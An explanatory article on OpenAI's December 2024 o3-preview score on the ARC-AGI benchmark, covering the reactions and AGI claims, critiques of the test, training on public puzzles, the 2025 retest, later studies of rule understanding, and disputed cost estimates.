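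Nat McAleese of OpenAI singled out ARC and FrontierMath because their questions were unpublished, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers. This was a good reason to take both seriously, although some semi-private ARC puzzles may have leaked through earlier tests of commercial models. The five results were not independent evidence, because one training method may have produced all of them and OpenAI chose which tests to present.

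### The claim that o3 was AGI

A few people said o3 was AGI, and *o3, Oh My* recorded several of them. Yana Welinder based the claim on the ARC score and later softened it to "partial AGI". Evan Mays, who worked on OpenAI's team for assessing dangerous capabilities, called o3 AGI and then deleted the post. Adam D'Angelo, an OpenAI board member, found it "wild" that the results were public and the stock market still wasn't pricing in AGI, and Elon Musk agreed. D'Angelo's remark was about o3's results in general, so it is unclear how much he relied on ARC.

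*Artificial Intelligence Software Structured to Simulate Human Working Memory, Mental Imagery* (2022), in a passage added after the announcement, describes o3 as "at least, a form of AGI". The passage cites the ARC score along with mathematics and programming, and it acknowledges that o3 makes strange mistakes and can't do everything an average person can. It also says o3 outperformed Fields Medal-winning mathematicians, but solving a quarter of FrontierMath's problems does not show that. The everyday successes the passage describes, such as help in a dispute with plumbers, came from GPT-4o.

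The economist Robin Hanson replied that it was "crazy wrong" to declare AGI whenever a machine reached human level on the latest test. He wrote that we had already seen dozens of such tests and might see dozens more before AGI. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, also thought people were reading too much into the ARC score. He pointed out that AI has a long history of people saying a benchmark requires superintelligence and then being disappointed by the system that beats it.

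The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *o3, Oh My* that o3 was almost certainly not AGI, but he thought Hanson's argument overlooked how few tests, like ARC, had been designed specifically to be hard for a machine without general intelligence. It didn't feel to him as if dozens more were left. This is a fair point about what ARC's designers intended, but brute-force programs had already solved about half of the private puzzles, so the designers may not have succeeded.

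The LessWrong post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated*, published two days after the announcement, gave a more careful argument for why a pass might matter so much. It argued that current AI fails at ARC probably for the same reason it can't replace most human workers, which is that it can't learn a new task from a few examples. A system that overcame this weakness might be able to do most jobs. The post didn't apply this conclusion to o3, arguing that OpenAI's use of ARC puzzles in training made o3's score incomparable with those of other language models.

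But the argument has a gap even without the training issue. Most jobs also require a worker to remember what happened last week, find out what is relevant and keep a long project on course. An ARC puzzle requires none of these, so learning from a few examples could be just one of several things that AI lacked. A commenter on *o3, Oh My* made much the same objection to the stronger claim that o3 would be AGI if it were as good at everything as it was at mathematics and coding. In the commenter's view, messy real-world tasks also require long-term memory and continuous learning, and a model with o3's level of skill in every subject could still be years from transforming the economy.

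### Objections to the test and to the demonstration

Melanie Mitchell was impressed by the score but thought the way AI systems were now solving ARC had defeated much of its purpose. In *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?*, she listed the assumptions that had attracted her to ARC: a solver should need little or no training on this kind of puzzle, learn each rule from a few examples, and not need much computation.

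The winners of the 2024 competition had already broken all three assumptions. They generated extra puzzles for training, made additional examples out of each test puzzle, and produced large numbers of candidate answers. Mitchell called this "the bitter lesson of ARC", after the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that large amounts of data and computing eventually beat human ingenuity in AI. In her view, o3 also broke the assumption about computing by using 1,024 samples per puzzle.

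Mowshowitz replied that o3 compared well with those winners. OpenAI had used about 300 published puzzles and a one-sentence instruction, far less preparation than the competition entries had received. Mitchell had seen no sign that OpenAI generated extra puzzles or examples, though she wasn't certain. The lighter preparation makes o3's result more impressive than the competition scores, but it does not show whether any of these systems had learned ideas they could use elsewhere, which was Mitchell's main question. She wanted tests at three levels: variations on a puzzle, new puzzles built on the same concept, and the same concept in a setting other than coloured grids. *Investigating Abstraction Capabilities of the o3 Model Using Textual and Visual Modalities* began this testing in 2025.

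Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud, of the Lab42 AI institute in Davos, which had run earlier ARC competitions, criticized the puzzles more directly in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They argued that ARC puzzles are an unusually convenient kind of problem. Each rule combines a small number of basic operations, such as moving, mirroring or recolouring, so the solver never has to work out what sort of problem it faces, which is often the harder part of solving one. The solver can also check any proposed rule against the examples before submitting an answer.

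A system can try an enormous number of rules on an ARC-AGI task and discard the failures without consequence. Most problems don't allow this. Pressing the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver who makes a mistake may have an accident. A robot can practise in a simulation first, but only if its designers already understand the situation well enough to simulate it. Pfister and Jud concluded that o3's score came from knowledge and computing power, and that trying out combinations like this could not be a basis for AGI.

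Part of this argument relied on Chollet's guess that o3 searched through vast numbers of possible solutions, but the token counts are not evidence of such a search. The low-compute run is also hard to reconcile with "massive trialling", since o3 scored 75.7% with only six attempts per puzzle. Nobody gave o3 a list of operations to combine. It received rows of digits and had to find its own way to describe them.

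Their point about feedback still holds despite these objections. o3 could check its guesses against the examples, but a person starting a business or negotiating a treaty has no comparable way to check theirs. The same limitation applies to some extent to the programming results, because a programmer can often run the code to see whether it works. It applies less to the mathematics and science results, since FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond don't let the model check its answer before submitting it.

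Pfister and Jud proposed testing AI in simulated worlds that it had never encountered, with a different goal in each. In one, the system might control a robot building shelter on Mars; in another, it might have to make a chemical element on a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe. They would judge a system more intelligent the more efficiently it reached its goals across such worlds and the less it knew beforehand. This is nearly the reverse of Chollet's criterion, because he looks for tasks that people find easy, while Pfister and Jud thought people need not be able to understand a test at all. Their proposal was only an outline, and it offers no way to compare a system with human workers.

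Marcus objected that OpenAI's livestream covered only mathematics, programming and one style of puzzle, all areas in which a developer can generate large amounts of practice material in advance. He saw no evidence that o3 would be reliable on open-ended problems, and no outsider had tested it across different kinds of task. He wrote that passing ARC might be necessary for AGI but was certainly not sufficient.

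That is right, but a pass could still justify a substantial change of mind. Suppose every AGI would pass ARC, and so would half of the lesser systems that a leading company might build. A pass would then double the odds that a system was AGI, which matters a good deal unless those odds were already tiny. Marcus also made a weaker argument, that OpenAI would have called the model GPT-5 if it had been robust across most problems. Mowshowitz replied that a company can develop two lines of models at once and combine them later if both succeed.

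A few days into the argument, Marcus collected other researchers' criticisms in *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*. Brenden Lake of New York University thought the test should never have had "AGI" in its name. A researcher at Google DeepMind pointed out that OpenAI's and Chollet's graphs made the jump from o1 to o3 look larger than it was by leaving out a Massachusetts Institute of Technology result about halfway between the two. The heaviest criticism was about the ARC puzzles in o3's training. Marcus accepted that the test had followed its own rules, but blamed OpenAI for giving many viewers the impression that it had shown more than it had.

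Thomas Dietterich, a veteran machine-learning researcher, told New Scientist that o3's score was "a very impressive leap in performance" but cautioned that outsiders knew too little about how o1 and o3 worked.

### What people working on AI safety concluded

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, was the most prominent safety figure to single out ARC. He chaired the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI risks published on 29 January. The experts who wrote it had finished in December, so Bengio added a note about o3. In the note, quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *Final report of the IPCC of AI*, he reported strong results in programming and scientific reasoning, and a breakthrough in abstract reasoning on a test that he and many other experts had until recently considered beyond AI's abilities.

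Bengio's admission that he had been wrong about a specific test is better evidence of surprise than most of the online reactions. He did not say in the note that o3 was AGI. He concluded that researchers urgently needed evidence on what the trends implied by o3 meant for safety and security, as reported in Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents*.

Mowshowitz relied much more on programming. He took seriously Bober-Irizar's finding about grid size, which would mean that general ability had improved less than it appeared. But he thought o3 might plausibly be at the level of AGI in coding, which he called "the one that counts most". He expected other abilities to follow before long, because an AI that is good at coding can help build the next AI. He advised people working on AI capabilities to move into safety.

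He also warned against extrapolating from the short gap between o1 and o3. OpenAI had delayed o1 for safety testing but announced o3 before starting such tests, so he put the real gap at four to five months. Part of the improvement had come from spending over $1,000 on a task, and a company can multiply that spending only a few more times. He thought a similar jump would take longer next time unless o3 itself sped up the research.

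Some people worried more about the order of announcement and testing than about any score. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, argued that a company should test a model this capable continuously during training, not just before release. Mowshowitz thought o3's training had probably been safe. His confidence was above 90% and perhaps above 99%, but not 99.9%. OpenAI invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access by 10 January. Brown drew his safety conclusion from FrontierMath. He wrote that if AI was surpassing the best human minds in some fields, research on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves needed to be a priority.

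Two days after the announcement, Nikola Jurkovic (2024) published *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, a post advising people who expected AGI by the end of 2027. He defined AGI as a system able to do 95% of the remote work that existed in 2022. He relied less on ARC than any of the other safety strategists. He wrote that he "didn't update much on o3" because he already expected AGI soon, and he intended the post partly for readers disoriented by o3.

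The milestones in his scenario came from software engineering, AI research, computer use and cybersecurity. He expected SWE-bench scores of around 85% by mid-2025 and AI agents that could complete coding tasks lasting several days by the end of 2026. He thought that even if these predictions came true, they would be weak evidence for his timeline, because benchmark results are so poorly connected to real-world effects. He believed the main priority for 2025 and 2026 was to find safe ways of handing research over to AI agents. He told readers to drop preparatory steps and try to do the important work straight away.

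### Why the computing mattered more than the puzzles

Two other strategists thought the most important thing about the ARC result was how much computing it had taken. By mid-January, Ryan Kidd, who helps run the MATS training programme for safety researchers, had published *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*. He listed the ARC score alongside those in mathematics, programming and science, and based one of his main arguments on a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, an estimate that ARC Prize later revised.

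Safety researchers had worried that a company could train the first human-level AI and then immediately run hundreds of millions of copies on the computers used to train it. That would be impossible if each task cost thousands of dollars. Anyone who stole the model would also need a great deal of money and hardware to do much with it. Kidd also hoped that people could supervise such models by reading their chains of thought, if developers kept the reasoning in ordinary language. Overall, he thought the change was mildly good for safety.

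The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied that this overlooked what a company could do with expensive answers. Each problem that o1 solves can become training material for o3, with the dead ends removed. A company can spend heavily on reasoning in its own data centres, then train a cheaper model to reach the same answers directly. High running costs would be a reason to keep the best models private, and outsiders might see only the later, cheaper versions. Kidd also withdrew one of his own points after a reader's objection. He had first assumed that reinforcement learning on chains of thought would reward sound reasoning steps, but came to think that more of this training would be bad for safety.

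Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, worked through both possibilities in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, published on 13 February 2025. His rule of thumb was that using ten times as much computing on answers improves performance about as much as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and then uses 10,000 times the usual amount of computing on each answer. Four tenfold increases at 0.7 each come to 2.8, so the model performs roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ operations.

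This was a problem for regulators, who had been using training computation to decide which models needed oversight. The European Union's threshold was 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order used 10²⁶. The model in the example would fall below both thresholds but perform like a model well above them.

Ord cited the ARC results only as evidence that spending on answers could grow this much. He reproduced ARC Prize's chart to show computing rising by a factor of 10,000 "without hitting a plateau". But the chart ran from o1-mini, a small model, to o3-preview, so the rise in scores reflected both extra computing and better training. It had only two points for o3-preview alone, too few to show whether a curve is levelling off. The chart is good evidence that OpenAI could put a lot of computing to use, but weaker evidence of how far a regulator should expect the trend to continue.

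Ord thought the consequences could be more serious if companies used the extra computing during training instead. His example was AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. It used search to find better moves than its neural network chose alone, trained the network to predict those moves, and repeated the process. After 40 days, the network played at about the level of a human professional without search, and far above any human with it. Ord did not know whether this would work for language models. If it did, a company might improve its models very quickly without outsiders noticing, because the EU's rules required oversight only once a company deployed a model. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, a later version of the work, kept the warnings about secrecy and shorter timelines.

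### Forecasts after the announcement

Public forecasts of AGI moved only slightly. Kidd reported in January that Metaculus's estimate for "strong AGI" had moved one year earlier, to mid-2031, when OpenAI launched o3. That estimate had ranged between 2031 and 2033 since March 2023, so a one-year change was not unusual. Manifold's estimate also moved a year earlier, from 2030 to 2029, but it had been fluctuating too.

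Neither change can be attributed to the ARC score. OpenAI announced the mathematics and programming scores at the same time, and forecasters may have been responding to those, to how quickly o3 followed o1, or to nothing in particular. Kidd suggested that forecasters might already have allowed for gains from longer reasoning. Changes this small would be consistent with that explanation, but also with the view that a puzzle score is weak evidence about AGI.

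Forecasts of benchmark results had been much further off. The small group on Metaculus had expected an 85% score on ARC in mid-2026, about 18 months later than it happened, and Besiroglu's FrontierMath estimate was a year too late. People had underestimated how quickly AI would pass particular tests, but their forecasts of AGI barely changed.

The stock market's reaction was no clearer. On the Monday after the announcement, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia outperformed the Nasdaq index by about 3%, but they had lost most of that gain by the time Mowshowitz finished his post. He thought investors had failed to notice what had happened.

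Some people who had reacted strongly later thought they had overreacted. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an employee of the European AI Office, writing in a personal capacity, recalled being "really freaked out" by o3's mathematics score. Glazer had also been shocked, and had expected o3 to win an easy gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Then OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller model that scored 20% on the same test and that the public could try. "In retrospect," the employee wrote, "it really looks like we over-updated."

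## Training on the public puzzles and the released o3, December 2024 to April 2025

When ARC Prize published the December scores, it labelled the model "tuned" and explained in a note that OpenAI had trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 puzzles). OpenAI gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without this training, so it could not tell how much of the score was due to the training.

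Many readers took "tuned" to mean that OpenAI had prepared a special copy of o3 for the test. OpenAI's staff denied this. One employee wrote that the company had used the same general model for all its o3 results, that the ARC puzzles were "a tiny fraction of the broader o3 train distribution", and that nobody had fine-tuned the final version for particular subjects. Altman was less clear on the livestream. He seemed to say both that OpenAI targeted the benchmark and that it had done no specific work on it, but he restarted the sentence and part of it is inaudible.

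Chollet considered the training legitimate. He said that OpenAI had adapted the model to ARC with the public training set, "which is what the public training set is for", and that, as far as he could tell, it had not generated extra puzzles. Some coverage went further than the disclosure, including Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*, which reported that OpenAI had fine-tuned o3 on the training set to get its score.

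Three hundred puzzles are a tiny fraction of any large model's training data, but they could still have made a large difference, because a developer can have the model attempt each one hundreds of times and reward the correct answers. OpenAI did not say whether it did this or only included the puzzles as text. It may have trained on only 75% of the puzzles so that it could use the other 100 to check progress on problems the model hadn't practised, as developers often do. That would mean OpenAI used the puzzles deliberately and did not just pick them up from the web, but this is a guess based on one number.

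In April 2025, ARC Prize described the same training more loosely, as 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". If that meant the full dataset of 1,000 puzzles, at least 350 of the 750 used would have come from outside the training set. Even if "dataset" meant only the 800 published puzzles, at least 200 of the 600 used would have come from the public evaluation set, and o3-preview's scores on that set would mean very little. The December wording is more likely to be right, because ARC Prize specified the public training set, as did the OpenAI employee, and did not present the later wording as a correction.

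### Three complaints about the training

People who said OpenAI had cheated could have meant that o3-preview memorised the test answers, that it learned the format and concepts from practice puzzles, or that OpenAI shaped the model's training to do well on the benchmark. The evidence is different for each claim.

Little evidence suggests that o3 memorised answers. The 300 training puzzles are separate from the semi-private ones. OpenAI could have seen the semi-private puzzles when ARC Prize tested GPT-4o and o1-preview on them, but the test requests contained only the examples and the test grid, not the answers. To train on the answers, OpenAI would have had to find those requests in its records and solve the puzzles itself, and nobody has produced evidence that it did.

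In their report on the 2024 competition, Chollet and his fellow organisers counted a score as overfit (too closely fitted to puzzles the system had already seen) if its public and semi-private results differed by more than ten percentage points. o3-preview's gaps of seven and four points were within that limit. This rule can identify a system that has memorised the public evaluation puzzles, but not one that has seen both sets or become better at ARC puzzles in general, because both scores would then rise together.

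o3-preview almost certainly did learn something about the format and concepts. The rules allowed this, since the public training set exists to teach them.

The post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated* argued that this training had turned ARC into "yet another test of memorizing rules". That overstates the problem, because a memorised rule rarely fits another puzzle, but the puzzles do resemble one another. Someone who has worked through 300 of them knows to look for symmetry, count the objects and check whether a line continues to the edge of the grid. These habits can raise a score without making the solver better at unfamiliar problems outside ARC.

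In the discussion below the post, its author added that people had to arrange for o3 to practise on ARC puzzles, because it had not decided to do so itself. If general intelligence requires countless skills like this one, a system whose developers must supply practice for each is still far from general intelligence. An AI that worked out how to approach ARC without such help would be much more impressive. This objection holds even if OpenAI followed every rule, and it is close to Chollet's own definition of intelligence.

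The evidence on whether OpenAI shaped its training around the benchmark is limited. A company can do this without training on any ARC puzzles, by trying several training methods and keeping the one that does best on a set of well-known tests. Altman's remark about targeting the benchmark suggests that ARC was one of those tests at OpenAI. The employee's denial covered only extra fine-tuning at the end, so it does not rule out this kind of selection. Most developers pay attention to benchmarks in this way, but it matters when comparing o3-preview with GPT-4o, which scored 5%, because OpenAI may not have paid the same attention to GPT-4o's ARC results.

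The post also argued that most of the score probably came from the ARC training, because OpenAI would otherwise have published an equally good result without it. The lack of such a result is weak evidence. If OpenAI mixed the puzzles into o3's general training, it may have had no finished version without them, and making one would have meant repeating part of an expensive process.

### How much ARC-specific training can add

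Experiments with smaller models show that training on ARC puzzles can greatly improve performance. The clearest are in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024), which used Meta's freely available Llama models. Without any ARC training, the starting model solved none of a sample of 80 public evaluation puzzles.

Akyürek and colleagues first trained the models on many generated puzzles. For each of the 400 public training puzzles, another researcher had written a small program that could produce endless new examples of the same rule. Akyürek and colleagues used these programs and had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write 6,426 more, each for a new kind of puzzle. They also rotated, reflected and recoloured the grids. After this training, a Llama model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) solved 18.3%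 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles.

The next step was test-time training. Suppose a puzzle has three examples. The researchers hid the answer to one and trained the model to predict it from the other two, then did the same with each of the others. They used rotations and other changes to expand these exercises to as many as 250. With these, they trained a small set of extra weights, starting afresh for every puzzle. The model then answered several rotated and reflected versions of the test grid, and a vote picked the two most common answers.

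With this step, the score rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, a much larger general reasoning model, scored 21% on the same puzzles. When Akyürek and colleagues started instead from a model that another group had trained on its own generated ARC puzzles, the score reached 53%. A smaller Llama model solved fewer than half as many puzzles when the rotated and reflected copies were left out. A model prepared with only new versions of the 400 public training puzzles did slightly better than one that also used puzzles written by GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

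A small model with heavy ARC training could therefore beat a far more capable model by a wide margin, which is a good reason to be careful about comparing o3-preview with models that had no such training. The team's best system, which also used programs written by a language model, scored 47.5% on the semi-private set and 62.8% on the public evaluation set. That 15-point gap counts as overfitting under the organisers' rule, and o3-preview's gaps were much smaller.

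These gains can't be used to estimate how much training on 300 puzzles helped o3-preview. Most of the improvement came from retraining on each test puzzle's own examples, and there is no evidence that OpenAI did this. The Llama models also started near zero, while OpenAI's o1 had already reached about 32%, so o3 probably had less to learn about the basics. Akyürek and colleagues saw a smaller gain, from 50.5% to 57.8%, when they used retraining during the test on BIG-Bench Hard. That benchmark consists mostly of written reasoning problems, and the model already did fairly well on it.

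ARC training also seems to help much more when a system can adapt to each new puzzle. According to Chollet and colleagues, no system that predicted the grid directly from a frozen network had scored above 11%, even though competitors had hundreds of thousands of generated puzzles to train on. (The 18.3% from Akyürek and colleagues was on the easier public evaluation set.) Training on 300 puzzles could not have raised an ordinary language model's score to 75.7%. But o3-preview could propose and test rules in its chain of thought, and training may have taught it which rules were worth trying.

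### The April 2025 retest

OpenAI released a model under the name o3 on 16 April 2025 and confirmed that it was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. ARC Prize ran the released o3 on the same 100 semi-private puzzles and published the results six days after the release. Users of this model can choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which controls how long it tends to reason before answering.

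| | o3-preview, December 2024 | Released o3, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private score | 75.7% low-compute, 87.5% high-compute | 41% low effort, 53% medium effort |
| Direct training on ARC puzzles | 75% of the public training set | none, according to OpenAI |
| Computing for each answer | up to a level not offered to the public | the levels available in the product |
| Input | text | text and images |
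| Tuning | no product tuning reported | tuned for chat and other products |

At medium effort, the released o3 answered 93 of the 100 puzzles, and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong. At high effort, it answered only 37, because most of its attempts failed or ran out of time. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left this result off its leaderboard.

The 82% figure is misleading because the 37 answered puzzles were not a random sample. Answers that came back sooner were more often correct, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that models had also failed with less computing. The model solved about 30 puzzles, so its true score could be anywhere from about 30%, if it would have failed the other 63, to about 93%, if it would have solved them all. The high-effort run therefore can't be used to compare the released model with o3-preview, which scored 75.7%.

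The released o3 was still the strongest publicly available model that ARC Prize had tested, although it scored under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the organisers' paper on that test, described its performance on the original puzzles as weaker than the preview's but still strong. The released o3 had no direct ARC training, yet it scored ten times as high as GPT-4o. That counts against the idea that OpenAI's reasoning models could solve ARC puzzles only after training on them, though ARC Prize thought the released o3 had probably been exposed to some of the public puzzles indirectly, since they are widely available online.

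### Why the fall does not measure the effect of training

The score fell by 22.7 points between o3-preview's low-compute run and the released o3's medium-effort run. It is easy to see this as the benefit of training on ARC puzzles, but several other things changed at the same time. As a rough approximation,

22.7 = effect of ARC training + effect of computing + effect of all other changes.

The fall in score could reflect differences in computing, product tuning and ARC training, and the results don't show how much each contributed. Computing clearly matters, since the released o3 gained 12 points in the retest when ARC Prize raised its effort from low to medium and changed nothing else. o3-preview also had six samples per puzzle to choose its answers from. If computing accounts for 12 points of the fall and product tuning made no difference, ARC training added about 11 points. If computing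 accounts for 18 and product tuning lowered the released model's score by another five, ARC training added almost nothing.

The effect could also be about as large as the whole fall, or larger. OpenAI had four more months to improve the model, and those improvements may have offset part of the loss from removing the ARC puzzles. If the improvements added 10 points and the reduction in computing took away 12, ARC training would account for about 21 points. The approximation also treats the effects as separate, although practice on ARC puzzles might help more when a model has more time to use what it learned.

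The gap between the two scores is also uncertain because there were only 100 puzzles. Its standard error is up to 6.6 points, so the underlying gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 36 points. The seven unanswered puzzles also count as reasoning failures in the released o3's score, though some may have been technical failures.

Some readers found it suspicious that the released o3 had no ARC puzzles in its training. A developer can't easily make a model forget particular examples, so OpenAI must have either gone back to a version from before it added the puzzles or trained the released model separately. The scores fit two explanations. OpenAI may have specially prepared o3-preview for the test after all, or it may have rebuilt the model for sale, with image input and lower running costs, and chosen a different mix of training problems.

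To isolate the effect of the ARC training, OpenAI would have had to train two versions of o3 from the same starting point, one on the 300 ARC puzzles and the other for the same time on unrelated problems. Everything else would stay the same, including the instruction, the number of samples and the limit on answer length. The difference between the two versions' scores would then be a fair estimate of the effect.

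This comparison would need more puzzles than the semi-private set contains to detect a modest effect. If both versions scored around 75%, a difference of up to about 12 points on 100 puzzles could be due to chance. On the 400 public evaluation puzzles, that margin would fall to about six points, and comparing results puzzle by puzzle would narrow it further. An outsider could have run the released o3 six times on each puzzle without OpenAI's help and chosen the most common answer. That would have removed some of the difference in compute, but not the other differences.

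### Whether correct answers rest on the intended rule

Later studies instead checked whether models had understood the puzzles they solved. *Do AI Models Perform Human-Like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, October 2025) tested the released o3 on ConceptARC and found that about 28% of its correct grids came with a wrong or unintended rule. In that run, the model could also write Python code. It solved 75.6% of the 480 puzzles, and for 54.8% of the 480 it gave both the right grid and the intended rule.

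In one puzzle the solver has to pick out a shape lying on a patterned background. A person would say that the answer is the shape on top. The released o3 instead looked for the one colour missing from both the first row and the first column, then cropped the grid around it. This worked for all three examples, but it would fail if a shape of that colour touched the top row.

OpenAI says it did not train the released o3 directly on ARC puzzles, so practice on the 300 puzzles is unlikely to have caused these shortcuts. They seem to reflect how such models handle grids of numbers more generally. The study can't show whether practice made o3-preview more or less likely to use them. Beger and colleagues also warned that a model's stated rule may not describe how it reached its answer, and that puzzles from the original ARC test sets may be harder to solve by shortcuts. For about a fifth of people's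 correct answers, the rule was missing or too unclear to classify, which makes the comparison with humans less certain.

When the researchers showed the puzzles as images, the released o3's accuracy at medium effort fell from 77% to 6%. Python code, which helped it read the images, raised its accuracy to 29%. Much of the drop was a problem with vision, since the model often misjudged the size of the grid in an image, and in about 27% of its failures with Python it had still stated the intended rule. The drop therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to handle rows of digits and not the ideas behind the puzzles.

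*PotARCin*, published by Beger, Yi and Mitchell in September 2026, tested understanding more thoroughly. It asks a model to do five things with each rule:

- write a program that carries it out
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new example
- repair a broken example
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

The researchers tested five models from 2026, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, on the 400 public training puzzles. The models gave the right grid for 63% to 89% of the puzzles but passed all five exercises for only 21% to 58%.

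Some of this drop is simple arithmetic, since a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each exercise would pass all five only 59% of the time. But when a model had written a correct program for a puzzle and failed another exercise on it, its wrong answer agreed with its own program only 21% of the time, so in most of these cases the model had found the rule but not followed it. The researchers ran most of the models at low reasoning effort and did not give people the same five exercises, so it is unclear how much better people would do.

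The models passed all five exercises only 1% to 8% of the time on 50 new puzzles the team wrote for the study. Familiarity with the public puzzles might explain part of the difference, but the team estimated that its new puzzles were harder than ARC-AGI-1. The team would need new puzzles of the same difficulty as the old ones to separate the two explanations.

### Gemini 3 and the ARC colour codes

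Stronger evidence that models had absorbed ARC material came from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In December 2025, ARC Prize (2025) published a line of reasoning that the model had written during testing. The model had received grids of digits, with no mention of ARC or of colours, yet it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC's own software uses for those digits. The pairings are arbitrary, and a model guessing at random among ten colours would get both right only about once in 90 tries. Gemini must have learned them from ARC material in its training data and recognised the format from the grids alone.

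Knowing that 3 is green does not help find a puzzle's rule, so this shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material but not how much it benefited. ARC Prize believed that knowledge of ARC material was helping models on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, but could not say by how much, or whether companies had trained on that material "incidentally or intentionally".

In their report on the 2025 competition, Chollet and colleagues described this as a new kind of overfitting. Keeping the test puzzles private stops a model from memorising the answers, but if they closely resemble the public puzzles, a reasoning model trained on a great deal of public ARC material can solve them by adapting what it already knows. Chollet and colleagues still regarded this ability as real progress, because earlier models could not adapt their knowledge that far.

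A year earlier, Chollet had defended OpenAI's use of the public training set, saying that was the set's purpose. The two positions are compatible if the amount of training matters, since 300 puzzles are far fewer than a model might find across the internet. But nobody had said how much training was too much. *PotARCin* notes that Anthropic also reported training Claude Opus 4.6 on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and that other leading models had probably had similar exposure.

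## What each puzzle cost, December 2024 to 2026

Critics also objected to the cost of the December result. Every published cost is an estimate by ARC Prize, because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. When OpenAI began selling a different o3 in April 2025, it told ARC Prize that customers could not buy the level of computing used for the December scores. ARC Prize made its estimates by multiplying o3-preview's token count by the price of another OpenAI model. It has twice changed the price it uses, and its estimate for one high-compute puzzle has ranged from about $3,400 to about $34,000.

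### Three prices for the same tokens

On the 100 semi-private puzzles, the low-compute run used 33.5 million tokens and the high-compute run used 5.7 billion. The three prices give these estimates:

| Price per million tokens | Low compute, per puzzle | Low compute, whole run | High compute, per puzzle | High compute, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 (o1), December 2024 | $20 | $2,010 | $3,420 | $342,000 |
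| $600 (o1-pro), March 2025 | $201 | $20,100 | $34,200 | $3.42 million |
| $80 (o3-pro), December 2025 | $27 | $2,680 | $4,560 | $456,000 |

The $80 price comes from a note that ARC Prize added to its report on 10 December 2025, when it switched to the price of o3-pro, a more expensive version of the released o3. The other two prices come from dividing ARC Prize's totals for the low-compute run on the 400 public puzzles by the 111 million tokens that run used. ARC Prize first put the total at $6,677, or $60 per million tokens, which was OpenAI's price for o1's output. In March 2025 it raised the total to $66,772, or about $601 per million, in line with the $600 that OpenAI charged for o1-pro.

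On the day of the announcement, ARC Prize gave no cost for the high-compute runs and said only that they had used about 172 times as much computing as the low-compute runs. Willison multiplied the low-compute cost for the public puzzles, $6,677, by 172 and got about $1.15 million. The cost calculated from token counts is about half that. The high-compute run on those puzzles used 9.5 billion tokens, 86 times as many as the low-compute run, and at $60 per million tokens that comes to $570,000.

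Toby Ord, a philosopher who had written about inference scaling that February, explained in a thread on X (Ord, 2025) that ARC Prize raised its estimate in March after noticing that it had priced o3-preview at a tenth of what OpenAI charged for o1-pro, a weaker model. That was a sensible reason to raise it, but o1-pro's price may have been too high to use for o3-preview. If o1-pro really took the most common of several parallel responses, as SemiAnalysis had said, its high price per token may have covered the tokens in the responses customers didn't see. ARC Prize's token count for o3-preview already included every attempt, so applying o1-pro's price could have counted the parallel attempts twice. Applying o3-pro's price may have the same problem.

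In March 2025, ARC Prize promised to update its estimate again once OpenAI announced a price for o3. The released o3 went on sale in April, but ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*, from mid-2025, still gave $200 per puzzle for the low-compute run.

o3-pro is probably the best of the three comparisons, as the closest relative of o3-preview that OpenAI sold for difficult problems. But its price dates from 2025, and Ord had warned in April that later prices might be a poor guide to what o3-preview cost in December. Retail prices also include any profit that OpenAI made. OpenAI did not publish its own computing costs, and it did not immediately respond when Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s record-breaking test score might have cost $30,000 per puzzle* asked for comment.

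### The $10,000 limit

ARC Prize caps the cost of a run at $10,000, so the 75.7% score's eligibility for its leaderboard depended on the assumed token price. The low-compute run stays under the cap at any price below about $299 per million tokens. It was well under the cap at o1's and o3-pro's prices, but cost twice the cap at o1-pro's. From March to December 2025, ARC Prize's own estimate of the run's cost was above the cap, although ARC Prize had announced the score as first on its public leaderboard.

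ARC Prize kept the low-compute result on its chart anyway, at $200 per puzzle, but left out the high-compute result. According to a leaderboard note quoted by Sherwood News, the chart showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. Ord took this to mean $10,000 per puzzle. The high-compute run would have met that limit at $3,420 per puzzle and exceeded it at $34,200. But ARC Prize's testing policy applies the limit to a whole run. The high-compute run therefore never qualified, because even the lowest estimate of its total cost was $342,000.

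ARC Prize has published results from runs that exceeded its $10,000 cost limit. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports runs on its newest test that cost between $17,000 and $50,000, although the notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still listed the limit.

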